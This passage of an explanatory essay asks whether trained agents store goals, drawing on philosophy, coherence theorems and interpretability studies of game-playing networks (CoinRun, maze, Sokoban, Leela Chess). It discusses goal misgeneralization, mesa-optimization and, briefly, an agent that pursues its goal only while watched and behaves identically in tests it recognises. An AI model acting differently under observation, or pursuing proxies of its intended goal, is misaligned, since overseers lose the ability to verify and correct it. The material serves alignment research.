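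Finding such a grader would confirm (A) for that agent but leave (B) open. To test for (B), researchers would have to change what the agent expects its grader to output without changing what it expects about diamonds. For example, they could convince it that a certain plan would produce no diamonds but would make its diamond grader return the highest possible score. An agent that wanted diamonds would reject the plan, while a grader-optimizer would carry it out.

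## The case that a goal need not be stored anywhere

The earlier positions place an agent's goal inside the agent, in a stored criterion, a collection of shards or a grader. On the fourth position, to have a goal is to behave in a certain way across many situations. For example, an agent has the goal of getting diamonds if it reaches them from almost any starting point and digs another route when a tunnel collapses. Something inside the agent must explain this behaviour, but the explanation need not include a criterion that the agent consults.

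### A chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known example in *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978). He was reviewing a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that wanting or believing something means having a sentence-like symbol for it in the head. Dennett reported that a designer of chess programs had complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because the program's opponents could expect to chase its queen around the board, but no line of the program expressed a preference for early queen moves.

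A chess program can tend to bring its queen out early even if its code contains no rule about early queen moves. This could happen if the program scores a position partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach, and searches only a few moves ahead. The queen can't move at all at the start of a game but can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board, so bringing her out early would tend to raise the score. The search would be too short to show how much time the program would lose in moving her to safety.

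Dennett later distinguished three ways a system can represent something. The system represents it explicitly if it contains a symbol for it and can read that symbol. The representation is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. It is tacit if the system's construction gives it the relevant ability without any such symbols. A diamond agent that looks up "diamond: 1 point" when it ranks plans represents the value of diamonds explicitly. If it stores only the facts that all gems are worth a point and that diamonds are gems, it represents their value implicitly, even if it never draws the conclusion. A reactive agent whose weights make it dig towards diamonds has the goal tacitly, much as a pocket calculator can add without a stored list of sums.

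Dennett held that people may attribute a goal to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. Nobody can follow a chess program's calculations during a game, so a human opponent has to ask what a player who wanted to win would do next.

The chess example shows that an agent can have one goal that it doesn't store, but not that an agent can work without storing any. Chess programs of that time chose moves by searching for positions with high scores, so the rival program probably had an explicit objective, with its tendency to move its queen early as a side effect. In a 1986 essay, Dennett suggested a more radical possibility, that flexible behaviour in nature can emerge from a great deal of "locally uninterpretable activity", which isn't originally for anything but comes to play small parts in some widely distributed process. A network that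 worked like this might have no component that anyone could label as its goal.

### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the standard objection to judging minds by behaviour. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own.

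A similar table for Minecraft could list the move an expert diamond hunter would make after every possible sequence of observations. The table and the expert would behave identically, though the table only retrieves entries and the expert thinks about diamonds. If the table doesn't want diamonds, then having a goal must depend partly on what happens inside the system.

Defenders of the behavioural view reply that a goal also concerns what an agent would do in other circumstances. If an update to the game turned diamond ore into gravel, the expert would look for diamonds elsewhere, while the table would go on listing the old moves. But the table's makers could add entries for such changes, just as Block's table already covers every conversation that could take place within the limit, including those that never will.

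Block's table would soon become too large to store. If each step can bring one of ten observations, a table for 100 steps needs $10^{100}$ entries, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So a real agent that copes with so many situations must work out its moves in a way that needs far less storage. This doesn't answer Block's point of principle, but it makes his table a poor model of any agent that engineers could build.

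One argument that an agent does store a goal is that checking every situation against a single goal would be a compact method. This makes a stored goal more likely in an agent that handles many new situations, but it doesn't prove that there is one, because a set of well-chosen habits can also be compact.

### Whether the agent would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

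Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. To find out whether the mouse is pursuing cheese, an experimenter could put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and run enough trials for the mouse to notice. The experimenter could instead make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. In either case, a mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left. A mouse that turns right out of habit would have done equally well in the original set-up, but it won't switch.

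The experimenter doesn't need to examine the mouse's brain, so the definition suits the fourth position. But it also implies, oddly, that a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, a thermostat already on the wall would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights no longer change.

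They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But it means a trained network could find diamonds very competently in the ordinary game without counting as an agent that pursues them. That would change if training had covered many versions of the game. A policy with memory might then detect during play that ore had started to yield gravel, and search for diamonds elsewhere without any change to its weights.

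### What coherence theorems prove

The coherence theorems that defenders of a single stored objective cite start from the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay one coin to exchange something for an alternative it prefers. It starts with A and meets a trader:

1. The agent prefers C to A, so it hands over A and a coin for C.
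2. It prefers B to C, so it hands over C and a coin for B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it hands over B and a coin for A.

The agent now has what it started with, minus three coins, and the trader can begin again. This is called a money pump. It wouldn't work if the agent preferred A to C, because its preferences would then form a ranking with A at the top, and it would keep A.

A ranking doesn't settle how the agent should choose between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that does. It assumes that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences never run in a circle. It also assumes that combining two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse the preference between them, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If all this holds, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers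 gamble $L$ to gamble $M$ exactly when $L$ has the higher expected utility:

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $x_i$.

An observer can work out $u$ from the agent's choices. Suppose $u(A) = 1$ and $u(C) = 0$, and the agent must choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when $p$ is 0.6, then $u(B) = 0.6$. The scale is arbitrary, so values of 100, 60 and 0 for A, B and C would describe the same agent. Researchers can use this method with any system that answers such questions, including a language model.

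The theorem shows that an observer can describe the agent as if it maximised $u$, but not that the agent stores $u$. An agent that follows the three rules "take A over B", "take B over C" and "take A over C" can't be money-pumped, and it uses no numbers. With 100 outcomes, covering every pair would take 4,950 such rules but only 100 utilities. An agent with limited memory might well store the utilities instead, but that is a guess about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. The money pump doesn't even force an agent to have consistent preferences. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could protect its coins by remembering its past trades and refusing to complete a cycle.

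Shah argued that the theorems also say very little about behaviour. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and let $a$ be the agent's next action. For any agent that always responds to the same history in the same way, one can define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates this history above all others. Under a utility function chosen this way, the agent gets the highest possible utility at every step, whatever it does. Shah's example is a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Whatever twitches it makes, and even if it breaks down, some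 utility function ranks exactly that behaviour highest.

So an agent's behaviour maximising some utility function doesn't show that the agent is aiming at anything. Shah also used this to question the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories of the world and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the error wouldn't be catastrophic. Small errors are worth fearing when they concern something important, such as whether glass counts as diamond.

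The theorems constrain behavior more if the utility function can depend only on certain outcomes. If the agent cares only about which item it ends up with and about having more coins, it can't have a good reason to pay three coins to get back to A. But this restriction is an extra assumption. Defenders of the coherence argument reply that training justifies it. Most training rewards results, so a policy that wastes effort going in circles will lose out to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to care about outcomes, but it depends on facts about training, not on the theorems.

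Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments do push agents toward goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This seems right for an agent that already cares about its coins and notices that it keeps losing them, since it has a reason to change. But any change that stops the loss will do, and it need not involve storing a utility function. Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Any such connection has to depend on something that distinguishes the diamond hunter from the twitching robot.

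### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

One candidate is how much a goal helps an observer to predict the agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, they choose a utility function $U$ and ask how an agent that pursued $U$ would behave. The answer depends on how competent the agent is. For every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. They then find the policy in this set that best predicts the real agent, and measure how much better its predictions are than random guessing:

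$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \hat\pi(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\Pi_U$ is the set of predicted policies. The sum covers the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

Consider a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted policies then all have the form

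$$\hat\pi(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures competence. With $\beta = 0$ the mouse chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its success rate approaches 100%. The best prediction for this mouse is the one that also gives 80%, which requires $\beta = \log 2$. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choice is

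$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Random guessing gives $\log \frac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The difference is 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.19 nats per trial, an observer would typically need about 24 trials for the evidence to favour the goal by 100 to 1.

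A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because an observer can predict it equally well by assuming it avoids cheese. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same prediction. An agent scores 0 for any outcome it can't influence.

The measure was tested on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to cross from one corner to another without being blown over a cliff. Scores fell towards zero as good policies were made to act at random more often. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four also lowered the score for the real reward, though the policies were still optimal, because hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed higher when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent. The agents always went to the nearest target squares, so a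 narrower goal than the real one described them better.

The twitching robot now scores 0 for any goal about the world, as long as its twitches are truly random. But the result depends on which variables the observer includes. If the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. An agent may also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something the observer didn't think to measure.

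The measure also covers only the situations an agent gets into. Two almost identical policies could score very differently if a different first move led them to spend the rest of the time in different situations. And the measure can't always distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence one thing only through another, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. They granted that researchers who could read a network's algorithm might do better on these points, but thought behavioural methods were more practical at the time.

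### A world model without a stored objective

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour can also reveal some of what an agent must contain. They consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input and chooses actions based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

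The theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current one in full, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The environment's probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always has at least two possible actions.
- For every goal up to some depth $n$ greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

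Let $P$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. The estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and within about 0.011 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001.

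The observer asks the agent to choose between bets. Suppose that hitting a certain rock breaks it 30% of the time. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve either by hitting rocks of this kind 100 times and breaking at most $r$ of them, or by hitting them 100 times and breaking more than $r$. The agent's actions show which of the two it is trying to achieve. When $r$ is 10, a perfect agent will try to break more than 10, and when $r$ is 50, it will try to break at most 50. It switches when $r$ is about 30, so the observer can infer that the probability is about 30%. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. The observer can reconstruct how the whole environment works by repeating this for every state and action.

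The proof applies regardless of how the agent works inside or how it was trained, but it requires the agent to be good at multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues show that nobody can work out these probabilities from an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

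The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions because, at every depth, they failed completely at some goals. The estimates were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

None of this shows that the agent has an explicit objective. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. The theorem works out the world model from the policy and a goal that the observer supplies, so it can't show that the goal was stored in the agent. A household robot of this kind would clean or cook according to the message it received that morning. A defender of stored goals could reply that the robot must at least have the standing goal of doing what the message asks, but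 that goal could be as tacit as the chess program's goal concerning its queen.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with its world model, either. Richens and colleagues say that the model is "encoded in the agent's policy" and make no claim about what the agent uses it for. An enormous lookup table that met the theorem's conditions would also encode the model, because an observer could work out the probabilities from its entries. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

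Even so, the result goes beyond the coherence theorems, which can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Here, an observer can recover the real probabilities only if the policy in some way reflects them. But if an agent contains whatever an observer can infer from its policy, it may also contain a goal in the same weak sense, since inverse reinforcement learning can recover one under suitable conditions. That goal would be a property of the policy as a whole, and the agent need not consult it when it acts.

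### What this asks of alignment

If a goal is a pattern of behaviour, designers need to produce the right pattern, but they don't have to install an objective or find out whether the agent has one. This view fits well with the version of the first position that scores whole policies. It fits less well with inner alignment as Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019, because the agent may contain no criterion to compare with the training objective.

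The designers still have to know what the pattern is. On this view, an agent that always seeks diamonds and an agent that seeks them only while someone is watching have different goals, but they behave identically in every test that they know is a test. Experiments like the one with the icy floor help, since they change what an agent's actions lead to and give it time to respond, but they can't cover every change that matters. So the fourth position explains what it means for an agent to have a goal, but gives designers no way to be sure which goal an agent has.

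Inspecting the network may not help anyone correct a tacit goal. An inspector could in principle read and correct an explicit objective, but a tacit goal is not stored as an item in the network, so failing to find one is not evidence that the agent lacks the goal. An inspector who understood all the causes of the agent's behaviour could still predict it. The imagined chess program brings its queen out early because it counts reachable squares and searches only a short way ahead. Neither cause is specific to the queen, and changing either would affect how the program plays every other piece.

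Finding a description of a goal inside an agent wouldn't show that the goal affects its behavior. Shah points out that an agent could contain accurate predictions about the world that have no effect on what it does, and the same could be true of a stored goal.

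## What has been found inside networks trained to play games

Researchers can test whether something inside a network affects an agent's behaviour by changing that thing and watching what the agent does. They usually edit the network's activations, the numbers it computes from each observation, rather than its weights. Games suit these experiments because the networks are fairly small and it is easy to see when an agent goes to the wrong place. A network might represent its goal, a plan for reaching the goal, or a score for choosing between plans, and finding one of these doesn't show that the others are there.

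### Agents that go where the reward used to be

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in situations unlike its training but pursues something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. An agent that gets stuck or walks into enemies has failed in a different way, because its skills haven't carried over.

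In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Another agent, trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved.

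A third agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, much like Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent in a maze full of red doors. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem in the test, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent that hoarded keys comes from the same study. It sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach keys it already had, which were shown in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

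The reward function was correct in the coin and cheese experiments, but "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

To distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$ through a level. According to the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. According to the second, it is a device that follows some policy $d$ without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

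$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each reward function or policy was beforehand. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if the policy earns little reward in the new setting even though $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 0.067 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started somewhere else.

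This test looks only at behaviour, so it can't show whether the agent stores its goal. An agent that always runs right might have no representation of the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) connects the problem to averaging reward over training levels. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand wall in one training level in 1,000. A policy that ignores such coins loses at most 0.01 from a possible average reward of 10, so training does little to correct it. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward on a level and the highest reward any policy could get there. On the rare levels, ignoring the coin has a regret of 10, so a training procedure designed to minimise the worst expected regret would concentrate on them.

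The paper proves that a policy can misgeneralize even if its average reward is close to the best possible, but not if its worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret. So designers may be able to reduce misgeneralization by changing which situations the agent trains on, without rewriting the reward. But they have to anticipate the problem and include some training levels where the coin isn't at the wall.

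### Why a critic is not evidence of a grader

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with an actor-critic method, as was used for DreamerV3. The agent therefore had, by design, a value function (the critic) that returned scores, whether or not its policy (the actor) used those scores when acting.

The actor and the critic often share most of their layers, so some activations may carry information about future reward only because the critic was trained to predict it. A researcher who can read the expected reward from these activations hasn't yet shown that the policy uses it.

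In CoinRun, the actor and the critic had learned different things. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor trying to keep this estimate high would have stopped there, or come back after passing through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

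So training with a critic produced an actor that did not aim for high scores from the critic. This fits Turner's claim that training an agent on reward need not make it pursue reward. The actor might still compute its own score, different from the critic's, but the experiment's results can be explained without one.

### A maze network that tracks the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal itself inside one of the maze networks from the misgeneralization experiments, which has 3.5 million weights. Turner supervised the study. During the network's training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in a five-by-five block at the top right, and in the tests it could be anywhere in the maze.

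Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the walking and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the walking distance. It would not matter to a reward-maximiser, since the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues, which is roughly what Turner means by shards.

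About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the rest of the network used them, they replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else.

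They could also steer the agent by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, to a large positive number. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited position. Editing all 11 channels instead of one raised the average probability, per step, of moving along the path to the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The agent remained hard to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the corner.

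These edits changed where the agent went, but it is less clear that they changed its goal. Someone who wants cheese will go to the kitchen if you convince them the cheese is there, but their goal is still the same. A channel that marks the position of the cheese could work the same way. It would be part of the agent's representation of the maze, and the tendency to approach whatever it marks would be elsewhere in the weights.

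Another of the study's experiments supports this reading. Let $A(m,c)$ be the activations at the start of maze $m$ with cheese at $c$, and let $A(m,\varnothing)$ be the activations without cheese. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the two:

$$v = A(m,c) - A(m,\varnothing)$$

Subtracting $v$ from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. But at the starting square, $A(m,c) - v$ equals $A(m,\varnothing)$, so from that layer on, the network computes exactly what it would if the maze had no cheese. Mini and colleagues note that the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding $v$ did not change how often the agent went for the cheese, though one might have expected a change if $v$ measured the strength of the agent's attraction to cheese.

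The network therefore represents the location of one of its goals, and the policy uses this representation. The study found no plan and no component that scored routes. Tendencies to approach the cheese and the corner, each stronger in some mazes than others, would be enough to explain the behaviour.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The puzzle game Sokoban is better suited to looking for plans. The player pushes boxes onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers used levels with four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares. An agent typically gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step.

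In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning, that is, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network's memory is a stack of grids that line up with the board, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. The network generalised well to new levels and solved more of them when it had extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this behaviour as a sign of planning, although a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also have produced it.

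Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of activations, on the network's activations at each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

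When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the activation pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long route. With edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

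Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in a network they had trained, and tested them on difficult levels that weren't built for the purpose. Their probe could predict a box's movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the edit about half the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have jammed a box against a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this was because they had edited only one square and the rest of the network's plan still contradicted it, though it might also mean that the network checks its moves.

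The agent also often walked in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to plan. However, a probe for detecting circling from the network's activations performed poorly. The agent behaves as if it had the goal of gaining time, but there is no sign that it stores such a goal. A failed probe is weak evidence, but this is the result we would expect for a tacit goal under the fourth position.

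### Whether the Sokoban network scores its plans

A network could have a plan without comparing it with another. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates plans comes from examples in some levels where it first planned a direct but impossible route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. That looks like evaluation, but their probes couldn't show what caused the change.

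In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked directly for scores. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. A probe that read the whole board recovered almost all of the variation in the critic's estimate, but the critic shares its layers with the actor, so those layers had to contain information about value. Using probes on individual squares, they found nothing that looked like separate values for separate plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search in this sense.

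Later work has made that conclusion partly out of date. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent future movements. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. Erasing the 59 movement channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen movement channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

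Because each channel has a clear meaning, the weights that connect the channels reveal how the network builds a plan:

1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and activate the movement channels next to them.
2. Others extend these beginnings one square at a time. An active "push right" square activates the next square to the right, and mirror-image weights extend the path backward from the target. Going straight on has larger weights than turning.
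3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, so another path can develop.
4. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last two steps by interfering with them. When they forced the activation at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it. They also built a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, and normally one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

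The second step amounts to part of a transition model, the part of a world model that predicts the next state from an action. The weights encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, although nobody gave the network such a model. The researchers found some of this information in particular weights that the network uses to plan, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem does not establish where in an agent such information is.

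Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the movement activations to a value function. Targets strengthen a path's activations, obstacles weaken them, and the agent follows the path with the stronger activations. But they point out that the activations don't measure reward. Each step reduces reward by 0.1, so a longer path should have a lower value, but it doesn't. The network usually takes the shorter path because the two ends of that path meet sooner, which gives it time to suppress the longer one. The researchers used this timing effect to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

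They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, in the loose sense of a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and that this settles whether such agents exist. The network less clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition. The Sokoban network represents the targets explicitly, and it develops several paths and discards some. But no component represents its preference for short paths, just as none represents the chess program's tendency to move its queen early. The preference results from the speed at which paths grow.

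It is also doubtful that the network has a grader. The agent uses the movement activations before acting, and editing them changes what it does, but they fail the strict test for a grader because they aren't separable from the plan. The same activations represent both the plan and its score, so a researcher can't change how the network scores a route without changing the route. A better test would be to alter whatever makes the network push boxes towards targets and see whether it then planned equally well to push them somewhere else.

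Taufeeque and colleagues think that the critic, the network's official value function, probably estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the plan. If so, the network calculates the score from a plan it has already made, rather than using the score to choose the plan as a grader would.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It focuses on one trained network, but its main findings also held for four others trained from different random starting points. It covers only one architecture and one game, and the architecture suits the game unusually well because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary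 environment.

### Chess programs that search and chess networks that don't

Some game-playing systems use a grader because their programmers built them to. AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The search tries out moves and replies. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the value of each new position, and the search passes these estimates back up the tree. The search explores moves that lead to high values more, and the values determine which move the program makes.

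The same design works in Sokoban. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Racanière, Weber and colleagues (2017) built such a system to compare with their own agents. They trained a value network on 100 million positions labelled with the reward that followed, then combined it with a perfect model of the game and a tree search. The program took the move with the highest estimated value. This system clearly passes the strict test for a grader, because an engineer could replace the value network with one that gave high values to positions with boxes in corners, and the search would find ways to put them there.

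AlphaZero uses its value function to help choose every move, whereas the CoinRun agent used its value function only during training. But AlphaZero's programmers wrote the search and connected it to the value function, so its design doesn't show what training tends to produce. To learn whether training can produce a search, researchers have to study the network without that hand-written search.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, looks ahead. The researchers chose puzzles with a single best line of play that was difficult to find without looking ahead. Suppose White should give up a knight now because a rook can deliver checkmate on a certain square two moves later. If the network has looked ahead, its activations at the rook's future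 square should affect how strongly it favours the knight move. The researchers replaced the activations at one square at a time with activations from a different run of the network. Replacing them at the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects. They also found a single connection between squares that carried information about future moves. When they cut it, the network became much less likely to choose the right move.

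Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. They also had no detailed account of the algorithm. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one possible sequence of moves. How it does this varies greatly from one position to another. The network still may not score each sequence and choose the best one, since it could represent several and then choose partly by habit.

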